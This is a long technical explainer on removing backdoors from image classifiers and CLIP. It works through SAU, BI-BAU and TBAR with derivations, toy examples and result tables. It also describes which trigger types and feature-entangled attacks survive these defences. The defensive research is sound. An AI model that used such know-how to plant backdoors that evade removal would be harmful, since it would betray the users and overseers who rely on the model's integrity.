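*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error under perturbation into its ordinary error and a boundary error. The boundary error comes from images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to another class for a perturbation to change the prediction. Reducing it means moving the boundary between classes, which can put other clean images on the wrong side. With a perturbation limit as large as 0.2, nearly every image is that close to another class.

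SAU should lose less accuracy because it ignores examples like the dog and the frog, and for the cat it accepts any label other than the backdoored model's. Wei and colleagues tested each half of the method separately on Tiny-ImageNet by replacing it with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. LF is a trigger smoothed to remove fine detail. Each table cell gives CA, then ASR, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The undefended models had a CA of about 56%.

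| Search for perturbations | Weight update | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | SAU's | 50.6 / 0.3 | 51.5 / 0.02 | 51.3 / 0.7 |
| shared | ordinary | 37.2 / 0.3 | 38.4 / 1.8 | 36.7 / 0.2 |
| ordinary | SAU's | 53.1 / 28.6 | 53.2 / 69.2 | 52.6 / 68.7 |
| ordinary | ordinary | 46.7 / 2.5 | 46.4 / 38.0 | 46.7 / 13.7 |

The shared search accounts for the drop in ASR, but it does not preserve accuracy by itself. With the ordinary weight update, switching to shared examples lowered CA by another eight to ten points. SAU's weight update preserves the accuracy. This fits a little awkwardly with the theory, which motivates the method by the accuracy lost when unlearning irrelevant examples. Forcing the true label onto strongly perturbed images seems to be what lowers accuracy, whichever images they are. SAU's update also includes a loss on clean images, which standard adversarial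 training lacks, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that loss from that of the weaker requirement on perturbed images.

The weaker demand can leave triggered images misclassified even when the model no longer assigns them to the target class. In a CIFAR-10 model with the VGG19 architecture and a BadNets backdoor, SAU cut ASR to 0.08%, but the model classified only 32.8% of triggered images correctly. It assigned nearly all the others to wrong classes other than the target. That would still be enough for an attacker who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised.

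### SAU's own results

The experiments used BackdoorBench's implementations of seven attacks and six competing defences, with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned and a ResNet-18 variant as the classifier, the results were as follows (CA, then ASR, in per cent):

| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
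| BadNets | 92.6 / 88.7 | 89.9 / 1.2 | 88.8 / 2.5 | 90.5 / 1.4 |
| Blended | 93.7 / 99.6 | 93.7 / 99.6 | 88.4 / 35.9 | 91.3 / 5.6 |
| IAD | 91.5 / 90.2 | 91.5 / 90.2 | 91.3 / 7.6 | 91.1 / 2.0 |
| LF | 93.4 / 98.0 | 93.4 / 98.0 | 87.3 / 34.6 | 91.3 / 2.6 |
| SIG | 93.6 / 97.1 | 93.7 / 97.1 | 86.4 / 5.7 | 90.9 / 1.0 |
| ISSBA | 93.3 / 94.9 | 91.0 / 0.8 | 87.2 / 3.9 | 91.2 / 1.4 |
| WaNet | 91.8 / 85.5 | 91.8 / 85.5 | 89.7 / 4.2 | 91.7 / 3.6 |
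| Average | 92.8 / 93.4 | 92.1 / 67.5 | 88.4 / 13.5 | 91.1 / 2.5 |

Neural Cleanse returned most models unchanged because its outlier test found nothing. SAU had a lower ASR than I-BAU on every attack and was more accurate on all but IAD. On average, it also classified 78.3% of triggered images correctly, against 66.2% for I-BAU. The differences were largest on Blended and LF. I-BAU did fairly well on image-specific triggers even though it uses a universal perturbation. Wei and colleagues ran SAU for 100 epochs and left I-BAU at BackdoorBench's default settings, so the two methods may not have had the same amount of training.

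On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, I-BAU barely reduced the ASR, leaving it at 98.3% for BadNets and 93.0% for Blended, while SAU brought both below 1% after 20 epochs. SAU also worked under much heavier poisoning, leaving an ASR of 4.6% when half of the CIFAR-10 training images carried the Blended trigger.

SAU was less reliable elsewhere. At 5% poisoning, the attack success rate after SAU was still 44.3% for LF on Tiny-ImageNet and 73.5% for SIG on CIFAR-10 with VGG19. Clean accuracy looked normal in both cases, so a defender would have no warning of either failure.

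### Triggers outside the permitted set

The bound requires $\mathcal S$ to contain the change that the trigger makes to every clean image. A trigger can be hard to see and still violate this condition, because an L∞ limit is a poor measure of visibility. For example, a warp that shifts a sharp edge by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it can turn a dark pixel into a bright one. The first version of "Shared Adversarial Unlearning" calls the condition mild because attackers want their triggers to be hard to see. Wei and colleagues rightly dropped that remark from the conference version.

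SAU's clearest failure was against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where the trigger's average L∞ norm was 0.348, above SAU's limit of 0.2. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.172, within the limit, and SAU removed the backdoor. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger norm, which is plausible, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

The condition predicts the other results less well. A white BadNets square changes a black pixel by 1, five times the limit, yet SAU still removed the backdoor on both datasets. Mu and colleagues' observations suggest that a perturbation within the limit may excite enough of the same neurons as the square, but the bound doesn't cover that case. Blended mixes in its second picture at a strength of 0.2, so it never changes a value by more than 0.2 and always meets the condition, but SAU left it at 11.6% when 30% of the training images were poisoned.

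Raising the limit would allow more triggers, but also more perturbations unrelated to the backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggest searching over several kinds of perturbation at once, as Gao and colleagues did by combining L∞ and spatial changes. Spatial changes could imitate a warp directly without a large L∞ limit.

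## What an adversarial example must do to remove a backdoor and nothing else

SAU keeps some adversarial examples that are unrelated to the backdoor, such as the ship that both models label "lorry". Zhu and colleagues look for a rule that would exclude such examples. They first work out how fine-tuning must change the weights to remove only the backdoor, then which images would cause that change.

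### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

A network that learns a new task often becomes much worse at an earlier one, because both tasks use the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning (training one model on a series of tasks) mostly try to prevent it, but Zhu and colleagues want to use it to remove backdoors. They treat a purified model as the result of learning three tasks in turn: clean classification, the backdoor, and unlearning. The weights after these tasks are $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$, respectively. Unlearning should make the model forget the backdoor but not clean classification.

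Their analysis uses a linearised network. For small changes in the weights, a straight line approximates each output well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + g(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, and the gradient $g(x)$ measures how much the output for image $x$ changes as each weight changes. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In the theory of very wide networks, $g(x)$ barely changes during training, so the approximation holds throughout. The dot products between the gradients of different images form the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If two images have perpendicular gradients, a training step on one doesn't change the output for the other.

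The output for $x$ changes by $g(x)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_c)$ between the end of clean learning and the end of unlearning. Zhu and colleagues measure forgetting as the sum of these squared changes over a set of images. The measure includes any change in output, even an improvement.

### Complete backdoor unlearning

Unlearning is complete, in their definition, if

$$f(x;\theta_u) = f(x;\theta_c)$$

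for every clean image and every triggered image. The purified model must give the outputs of a model that never had a backdoor.

This definition is stricter than an ASR of zero. Suppose a purified model labels a stickered stop sign "yield" instead of the attacker's "speed limit". The attack has failed, but unlearning is incomplete if the never-backdoored model would have labeled the sign "stop". The definition doesn't require perfect accuracy. If a sticker hides so much of the sign that the never-backdoored model mislabels it, the purified model should give the same wrong label. A defender can't check any of this directly because they have neither the trigger nor the never-backdoored model.

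The definition constrains the model's outputs but not its weights. In the linearised network, this is enough to keep the backdoor from returning easily. Each training step depends only on the current outputs and the fixed gradients, so two models that agree on all these images would still agree after the same retraining on them, and an attacker would have to implant the backdoor from scratch. In a real network, the gradients depend on the weights, so two models with identical outputs may respond quite differently to retraining.

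### Proposition 1: move against the backdoor

Let $b=\theta_b-\theta_c$ be the weight change that installed the backdoor and $u=\theta_u-\theta_b$ the change made by unlearning. Complete unlearning requires

$$g(x)\cdot(b+u)=0$$

for every clean and triggered image. A backdoor that leaves clean outputs alone has $g(x)\cdot b=0$ for clean images, so $u$ must be perpendicular to their gradients too. For triggered images $g(x)\cdot b$ is not zero, and $u$ has to cancel it.

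From this, Zhu and colleagues conclude that $u=-b$. In Proposition 1, they state that the gradient of every unlearning example should be parallel to $b$, so that training moves the weights in the opposite direction, and perpendicular to $\theta_c-\theta_0$, the weight change from learning the clean task. They describe these conditions as necessary.

A network with three weights shows that they are not. Let clean images have the gradient $(1,0,0)$ and triggered images $(0,1,0)$, and let the backdoor shift be $b=(0,2,0)$. The table shows how far each output remains from the never-backdoored model's output after different unlearning steps.

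| Unlearning step $u$ | Clean output | Triggered output | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,-2,0)$ | 0 | 0 | yes |
| $(0,-2,5)$ | 0 | 0 | yes |
| $(0,-1,0)$ | 0 | 1 | no |
| $(1,-2,0)$ | 1 | 0 | no |

The step $(0,-2,5)$ points 68 degrees away from exact opposition but still works, because the third weight affects neither output. Exact opposition, $u=-b$, is thus sufficient but not necessary. The proof wrongly infers that $b+u$ must be zero because its dot product with the triggered gradients is zero. The step $(0,-1,0)$ has the right direction but only half the required length, so the right direction alone isn't sufficient.

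Real networks allow many steps like $(0,-2,5)$. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and their triggered copies, with ten class scores each, impose at most a million conditions. But a change that affects none of these images may affect others, so exact opposition would still be the safest choice for a defender who knew $b$.

Individual examples don't have to meet the conditions if their combined update does. Suppose two unlearning images have gradients $(0.5,1,0)$ and $(-0.5,1,0)$. Neither gradient is parallel to $b$ or perpendicular to the clean gradient, but a step of size 1 against each gives a combined update of $(0,-2,0)$, which is both.

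### Proposition 2: two models, two labels

Proposition 2 turns the condition on weights into one on images. A useful adversarial example $\tilde x = x+\delta$ should satisfy

$$f(\tilde x;\theta_b)=y_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(\tilde x;\theta_c)=y,$$

where $f$ now stands for the predicted label, $y_t$ is the target class and $y$ the image's true class. The backdoored model must fall for the perturbation, and a never-backdoored one must not.

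With "aeroplane" as the target class, a perturbed image of a cat qualifies if the backdoored model labels it "aeroplane" and the never-backdoored model labels it "cat". A perturbed image of a ship that both models label "lorry" does not qualify, because it exploits an ordinary weakness. An image of a cat under an aeroplane-shaped patch doesn't qualify either, because the never-backdoored model may also label it "aeroplane". SAU would accept all three at the start of a repair, when its two copies of the model are identical.

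In their proof, Zhu and colleagues assume that unlearning examples and triggered images have parallel gradients. They infer that every layer responds to both alike and conclude that both receive the same labels. The assumption can hold only approximately. In the fully connected network they analyse, the gradient for the first layer's weights has the input image as a factor. If the gradients were exactly parallel, every unlearning image would be a rescaled copy of every triggered image, which is impossible because the triggered images differ from one another by more than scale.

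Linearising the network gives a simpler argument for the rule. The two models' outputs for $\tilde x$ differ by $g(\tilde x)\cdot b$, so the gradient $g(\tilde x)$ has a component along the backdoor shift $b$ exactly when the outputs differ. Training on an image where the models agree exactly therefore can't push directly against the backdoor.

Proposition 2 is a good filter for irrelevant examples, but disagreement doesn't guarantee that the component is large. In the three-weight example, let the output be the target class's score minus the true class's, so that a positive value means the attacker's label. Suppose the backdoor raises it from $-1$ to $+1$ for triggered images. An adversarial example with gradient $(0,1,3)$ also goes from $-1$ to $+1$, so it satisfies Proposition 2. If the defender trains along this gradient until the example's output is back at $-1$, the weights move by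 $(0,-0.2,-0.6)$. The output for triggered images falls only to $0.8$, so the trigger still works.

BI-BAU, the method Zhu and colleagues build on these propositions, treats the never-backdoored model as an unknown and estimates it during the repair.

### Constant gradients and a reordered history

The argument holds only if $g(x)$ stays the same from $\theta_c$ through $\theta_b$ to $\theta_u$. That is plausible for a short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate, which changes the weights little. It is much less plausible for the training that produced the backdoored models, which Zhu and colleagues ran for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Networks trained this way usually learn new features, and their gradients change. The propositions are therefore best read as design rules whose usefulness has to be tested in experiments.

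The order of the tasks is also artificial. An ordinary poisoned training run mixes clean and triggered images, and the network learns the backdoor first. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore models training as a backdoor task followed by a clean task. Zhu and colleagues reverse the order so that the model has no backdoor at the end of the first task.

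To justify this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger in three ways:

- on all the clean and poisoned images together;
- for 20 epochs on the poisoned images and a tenth of the clean ones, then for 80 epochs on all the clean images and 1% of the poisoned ones;
- on all the clean images and ten poisoned ones, then on all the poisoned images and a tenth of the clean ones, for 100 epochs in total.

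All three runs ended with similar CA and ASR. This supports the reordering for BadNets, but BadNets is an easy case, with the largest angle between clean and backdoor gradients of any attack Zhang and colleagues scored. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the check with an entangled attack, where learning one task is more likely to disturb the other. The propositions are also about the direction in which the weights move, which CA and ASR don't measure.

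### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues measure how separate a backdoor is from ordinary classification by its orthogonality. They feed the model a batch of 1,024 clean images and a batch of triggered ones, average the gradient of the loss over each batch, and compute the angle between the two averages:

$$\text{orthogonality} = \arccos\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|}.$$

At 90 degrees, a small training step on one kind of image doesn't affect the average loss on the other. In practice, the paper treats about 70 degrees as orthogonal.

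High orthogonality helps a backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean images alone for 100, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. But high orthogonality also helps a defender who can find the backdoor's direction, because moving against that direction hardly affects performance on clean images.

Low orthogonality removes that advantage. Suppose the triggered gradient in the three-weight example were $(0.6,0.8,0)$, which is 53 degrees from the clean gradient. To lower the triggered output by 2, training on triggered images alone would move the weights by $(-1.2,-1.6,0)$, and the clean output would fall by 1.2. Training on clean images at the same time can correct this by making the total step $(0,-2.5,0)$. But this reliably protects only images whose gradients resemble those in the clean set, and a small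 clean set may not represent many images.

Linearity measures how linearly the neurons that carry the backdoor respond to small disturbances. Zhang and colleagues identify these neurons by their activity on triggered images, add random noise to their inputs, and fit a straight line relating the changes in input to the changes in output. The score is the $R^2$ of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect line. They link low linearity mainly to failures of detection, because a flat boundary no longer separates triggered images from clean ones. Low linearity probably makes unlearning harder too, because correcting the response to a perturbation that only resembles the trigger may not correct the response to the trigger itself.

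The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with ASR after two unlearning defences, NAD and SEAM. "Composite" uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger, and "Lira" uses learned, invisible noise.

| Attack | Orthogonality | Linearity | ASR after NAD | ASR after SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Lira | 72.8° | 1.00 | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Blended | 72.6° | 1.00 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
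| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Refool | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.0% | 27.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 93.9% | 52.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing defences are especially vulnerable to attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. SEAM's results fit this well, since it did worst on the two attacks with the smallest angles. NAD's failures don't follow this pattern. Of the 13 attacks with scores, NAD failed on two of the six with angles below 70 degrees and two of the seven above. It left Lira intact even though Lira scored high on both measures, but on GTSRB it cut Lira's ASR to 0.02%.

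Their experiments that hold the trigger pattern fixed are more convincing. When a BadNets-style patch worked on images of every class, the angle was 79 degrees and NAD left an ASR of 0.8%. They then trained models in which the same patch worked only on images of one chosen class, so the backdoor had to depend on that class's ordinary features. The angle fell to 47–50 degrees, and NAD left an ASR of 11.5–43.1%. The same change made Blended and WaNet triggers harder to remove.

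Zhu and colleagues class Refool, SIG and Narcissus as low-orthogonality attacks, citing Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' measurements support the label for Refool, but they put SIG at 72 degrees and don't include Narcissus. SIG's low linearity is a better reason to expect difficulty with that attack. Both SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, so the trigger appears only on training images of the target class. The network can then learn the trigger as one more feature of that class, which may entangle it with the class's other features in a way that an average angle doesn't measure.

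In Zhang and colleagues' tests, NAD failed to remove the backdoor and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Accuracy falls when a defence is strong enough to remove the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues designed two attacks that pull the features of triggered images towards those of the target class, and BI-BAU lost about 17.6 points of clean accuracy in removing these backdoors. They accept that an attack that entangles the features more strongly might defeat the method.

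### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Given Proposition 1, one could estimate the backdoor's direction in weight space and move the weights the opposite way, without adversarial examples. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its method, TBAR, builds on task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before, and subtracting it from a model's weights often removes the model's ability to do that task.

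If the defender knows the trigger, TBAR has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the backdoored model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. Call the new weights $\theta_{b+t}$.
2. Compute the trigger vector $\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b$.
3. Return to the backdoored model and subtract a multiple of the vector, $\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau$, choosing $\alpha$ by trying a range of values.

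In the three-weight example, the first step moves the weights along $(0,1,0)$, and the right choice of $\alpha$ gives $(0,-2,0)$.

Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training images in three datasets and used 2,000 triggered images to estimate each vector. The datasets were SUN397, which contains scenes, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which contain 100 and 1,000 classes of objects and animals. Each cell gives clean accuracy (CA), then attack success rate (ASR), before and after TBAR, as percentages averaged over four runs.

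| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 74.4 / 91.4 → 70.7 / 1.3 | 74.7 / 99.9 → 73.4 / 0.0 | 74.7 / 99.6 → 73.3 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.8 / 100.0 → 85.6 / 0.02 | 88.7 / 100.0 → 85.2 / 0.2 | 88.7 / 99.7 → 87.6 / 0.04 |
| ImageNet-1K | 67.2 / 93.6 → 63.9 / 2.0 | 67.5 / 99.9 → 66.1 / 0.0 | 67.6 / 99.9 → 65.8 / 0.0 |

The attack success rate fell to 2% or less in every case, while clean accuracy dropped by one to four points. A vector estimated on ImageNet-1K also worked on CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models with the same trigger, even though the SUN397 backdoor had a different target class. This suggests the vector captures the response to the trigger more than any particular label.

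These results are good evidence that some backdoors occupy a direction in weight space that a defender can remove almost separately. They are weaker evidence about the difficult cases, because the tests use BadNets, Blended and WaNet, none of which Zhu and colleagues class as entangled. CLIP is also extensively pretrained, and fine-tuning such a model may stay closer to the linear approximation than training a small network from scratch does.

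If the trigger is unknown, the defender first recovers a substitute by trigger inversion on clean images and computes the vector from that. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that this version removes the backdoor, beats existing defences and preserves "over 90% clean accuracy", presumably as a share of the original accuracy, which is how they report the 96% for the known-trigger version. TBAR then depends on how well the inversion works. If the recovered pattern exploits an ordinary weakness instead of the backdoor, the vector points in the wrong direction.

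## Expectation-maximisation with a maximum a posteriori objective: BI-BAU

Zhu and colleagues' rule is that a useful adversarial example fools the backdoored model but not a model that was never backdoored. The defender doesn't have the second model, so BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) uses the model being repaired as an estimate of it. It alternates between computing perturbed images with the current estimate and training on them to improve the estimate.

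### Blind inversion

An inverse problem involves inferring an unseen source from a measurement, using a forward model that describes how sources produce measurements. Sharpening a blurred photograph, for instance, requires knowing how the camera moved. Blind inversion is the harder case in which the forward model is also partly unknown. *DeepGEM* (Gao, Castellanos et al., 2021) applies blind inversion to blurred pictures and earthquakes. Seismologists locate an earthquake from the times its waves reach receivers on the surface. They need to know how fast waves travel through the rock below, but mapping those speeds requires knowing where the earthquakes were.

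Such problems have many solutions. A blurred photograph could come from a sharp scene and a strong blur, or from a blurry scene and no blur, and choosing between them requires prior assumptions about scenes and blurs.

Zhu and colleagues map unlearning onto this problem as follows:

| Role | Deblurring | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden source, $\tilde x$ | the sharp picture | the perturbed image |
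| Observed measurement, $y$ | the blurred photograph | the image's true label |
| Unknown parameters, $\theta$ | the blur | the weights of the never-backdoored model |

The analogy is loose because a blurred photograph comes from a real scene, so the inversion has a right answer. The defender has no recorded label from a never-backdoored model for the perturbed image, and instead takes the original image's label and looks for a perturbation that fits it. A label also carries much less information than a photograph. Countless perturbed pictures fit the label "cat", and so does the unperturbed one, so most of the guidance has to come from the other terms in the losses.

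### The lower bound and the two steps

A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of parameters that is most probable given the data and a prior, which is a probability assigned to each possible value before seeing the data. Here the defender looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise $\log p(\theta\mid y)$. Computing this directly means adding up the contributions of every possible perturbed image:

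$$\log p(\theta\mid y) = \log\int p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta)\,p(\tilde x)\,d\tilde x + \log p(\theta) + \text{const}.$$

The integral runs over thousands of pixel values and has no usable formula. Expectation-maximisation (EM) avoids it by introducing a distribution $q(\tilde x)$ over the hidden images, which can be any distribution at all. Since $\log p(\theta\mid y)$ doesn't depend on $\tilde x$, averaging it over $q$ leaves it unchanged. The definition of conditional probability then gives

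$$\log p(\theta\mid y) = \int q(\tilde x)\,\log\frac{p(\theta,\tilde x\mid y)}{p(\tilde x\mid\theta,y)}\,d\tilde x.$$

Multiplying and dividing by $q(\tilde x)$ inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

$$\log p(\theta\mid y) = \underbrace{\int q(\tilde x)\log\frac{p(\theta,\tilde x\mid y)}{q(\tilde x)}\,d\tilde x}_{L(q,\theta)} + \underbrace{\int q(\tilde x)\log\frac{q(\tilde x)}{p(\tilde x\mid\theta,y)}\,d\tilde x}_{\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\tilde x\mid\theta,y))}.$$

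The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the posterior, the distribution of the hidden images given the weights and labels. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so $L$ is a lower bound on the quantity the defender wants to maximise.

Suppose there are only two possible perturbed images, and for some $\theta$ the joint probabilities $p(\theta,\tilde x\mid y)$ are 0.3 and 0.1. Then $p(\theta\mid y)=0.4$, and its logarithm is $-0.916$. If $q$ gives each image a probability of 0.5, $L$ is $-1.060$ and the divergence is 0.144, which add up to $-0.916$. If $q$ is the true posterior, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is zero and $L$ equals $-0.916$.

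EM alternates between two steps:

- In the E-step, the defender holds the weights at their current value $\theta^{(t-1)}$ and chooses $q$ to bring the divergence to zero. By Bayes' rule, this means minimising the average over $q$ of $-\log p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta^{(t-1)})-\log p(\tilde x\mid\theta^{(t-1)})+\log q(\tilde x)$.
- In the M-step, the defender holds $q$ fixed and chooses new weights $\theta^{(t)}$ to maximise the average over $q$ of $\log p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta)+\log p(\theta)$.

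With exact steps, $\log p(\theta\mid y)$ can never fall:

$$\log p(\theta^{(t)}\mid y)\ \ge\ L(q,\theta^{(t)})\ \ge\ L(q,\theta^{(t-1)})\ =\ \log p(\theta^{(t-1)}\mid y).$$

The first inequality holds because $L$ is a lower bound, the second because the M-step maximises $L$, and the equality because the E-step makes the bound tight. The process can still end at a local optimum that is not global.

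### A model with two features

To illustrate the alternation, suppose an image has two features, the strength $s$ of the ordinary evidence for its true class and the strength $t$ of the trigger. The backdoored model computes the score $-s+3t$ and outputs the target class if the score is positive. A clean image $(s,t)=(1,0)$ scores $-1$, so the model labels it correctly. With the full trigger, the image becomes $(1,1)$ and scores $2$, so the model outputs the target class.

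The defender may change each feature by at most 0.6. For simplicity, suppose the E-step keeps $s$ fixed to preserve what the image shows, and changes the other feature to raise the backdoored model's score as far as this limit allows. The result is $\tilde x=(1,\,0.6)$, which scores 0.8, so the model assigns it to the target class.

Let the M-step be one gradient step of logistic regression with the true label. The loss is $\log(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is the score, and a step of size 1 subtracts $\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\,(1,\,0.6)$ from the two weights. The E-step returns the same $\tilde x$ each time because it uses the original backdoored model, which doesn't change.

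| M-steps taken | Weight on $s$ | Weight on $t$ | Score of $\tilde x$ | Score with the full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.69 | 2.59 | −0.14 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −2.16 | 2.31 | −0.77 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −2.47 | 2.12 | −1.20 | −0.35 |

Three steps are enough to defeat the full trigger on this image, even though training never used a trigger stronger than 0.6. After one step, the model already labelled the perturbed image correctly but the full trigger still worked, so a defender who stopped as soon as the adversarial examples were harmless would have stopped too early.

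The repair is also less thorough than the last column suggests. The weight on the trigger fell only from 3 to 2.12, and most of the improvement comes from the larger weight on $s$. An image with weaker ordinary evidence, $(0.5,1)$, still scores 0.88 and receives the target class. The extra terms in BI-BAU's losses are meant to focus more of the change on the backdoor.

### What the E-step maximises

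For each clean image $x$ outside the target class $y_t$, BI-BAU searches for a perturbed image $\tilde x$ that maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{in}} = -\,\text{CE}\big(f_b(\tilde x),\,y_t\big) - \lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{kd}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{prior}},$$

where $f_b$ is a frozen copy of the backdoored model and CE is the cross-entropy. The first term is highest when the backdoored model is certain that $\tilde x$ belongs to the target class.

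The term $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ stands in for the never-backdoored model's verdict. It borrows its form from knowledge distillation, which normally trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

$$\ell_{\text{kd}} = \alpha T^2\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_b(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,y\big).$$

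The KL term is small when the current model's probabilities for the perturbed image match the backdoored model's probabilities for the unaltered image, which are usually reliable. The cross-entropy term is small when the current model assigns high probability to the true label of $\tilde x$. A temperature $T$ above 1 would flatten the probabilities, but Zhu and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves them unchanged. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the cross-entropy term four times the weight of the KL term.

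BI-BAU therefore looks for images that the current model gets right and the original backdoored model gets wrong, whereas I-BAU and ordinary adversarial training look for images that the current model gets wrong. In BI-BAU, the search and the weight update both reduce the loss $\text{CE}(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)$, so the method isn't strictly a min-max problem, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a form of adversarial training.

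At the start of the repair, the current model is the backdoored model, so the search has to make one model give two different labels. In the two-feature example, with $\lambda_1=1$ and $s$ held at 1, the best compromise is $t=0.37$, where the model gives the target class a probability of 52.5%. The first perturbations are therefore weaker than the budget of 0.6 allows. The conflict eases as the two models diverge, and with the weights after three M-steps, the same search would use the full budget.

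The last term, $\ell_{\text{prior}}$, comes from Proposition 1, by which training on the perturbed images should move the weights directly against the shift that installed the backdoor. Checking this for every weight during the search would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues check it only in the final layer. That layer multiplies the network's features $z(x)$, the numbers that the earlier layers compute, by a set of weights $w$ to get the class scores. The gradient of a class score with respect to its own weights in this layer is just $z(x)$. They therefore use the change in features, $z(\tilde x)-z(x)$, as a proxy for the direction of training, and $w_b-w$, the difference between the backdoored and current final-layer weights, as a proxy for the direction of the backdoor:

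$$\ell_{\text{prior}} = \big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\ w_b-w\big\rangle - \cos\!\Big(\beta + k\,\frac{\pi}{2}\Big).$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and $\beta$ is the angle between the change in features and the clean image's own features $z(x)$.

The dot product is a rough guide. It uses only the final layer's weights, which in a ten-class ResNet-18 are about 5,000 of the network's 11 million. The formula also treats $w$ as a single vector, although the layer has one vector per class. The difference $w_b-w$ measures what the repair has changed so far, which may not be the backdoor. In the two-feature example, it is $(1.47,\,0.88)$ after three M-steps, which lies more along the ordinary feature than along the trigger. The difference is also zero at the start, so the dot product has no influence on the first search.

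The cosine sets how far the perturbation may damage the image's own features. It is best when

$$\beta = \Big(1-\frac{k}{2}\Big)\times 180^\circ.$$

At $k=1$ the preferred angle is 90 degrees, which corresponds to the perturbation $(0,\,0.6)$ in the example. This adds a new feature without weakening the clean features. At $k=0.5$ the preferred angle is 135 degrees, which corresponds to $(-0.6,\,0.6)$, so the search would weaken the clean features while adding the trigger. At $k=0$ the preferred perturbation points directly opposite the clean features and cancels them. Zhu and colleagues describe $k=0$ as full alignment with the backdoor, but the cosine does not involve the backdoor, so any such alignment has to come from the target-class term and the dot product.

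As $k$ increased from 0 to 1, clean accuracy rose gradually, and attack success tended to rise too, both before and after attempts to restore the backdoor. The effect was strongest for the attacks that are hardest to remove, such as Narcissus. This fits the geometry, because an entangled backdoor shares features with the class, and a perturbation at right angles to the clean features would miss the shared part.

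### What the M-step minimises

The M-step updates the weights to minimise the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean set plus

$$\mathcal L_{\text{out}} = \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,y\big) + \gamma_1\,\ell_{\text{inv-ewc}} + \gamma_2\,\ell_{\text{ewc}}.$$

The first term trains the model to give the perturbed images their true labels, as in the two-feature example. The other two terms control which weights change.

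Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard technique for preventing catastrophic forgetting. It lets a network change freely except in the weights that matter to an earlier task. BI-BAU uses it to protect clean classification:

$$\ell_{\text{ewc}} = (\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_c\,(\theta_b-\theta).$$

$F_c$ is the Fisher information matrix for clean images. It averages products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities, so its entries are large for weights that strongly affect the output on those images. Moving such a weight away from its value in the backdoored model raises the loss, while moving a weight that clean images hardly use costs almost nothing. (For a network with 11 million weights, the full matrix would have more than $10^{14}$ entries, so any implementation has to approximate it, usually by keeping only the diagonal.)

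In the two-feature example, a clean image uses only $s$, so the EWC loss, with its matrix computed at the starting weights, penalises changes to the weight on $s$ but not to the weight on $t$. The three M-steps moved the weight on $s$ by 1.47, which gives an EWC loss of 0.43, and the weight on $t$ by 0.88, which adds nothing. Including the EWC term would therefore shift the repair from $s$ to $t$, where the backdoor is. Setting the weight on $t$ to zero and leaving the weight on $s$ unchanged would defeat the trigger at any strength with an EWC loss of zero.

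The inverse term does the opposite for the perturbed images:

$$\ell_{\text{inv-ewc}} = \frac{1}{1+(\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_u\,(\theta_b-\theta)}.$$

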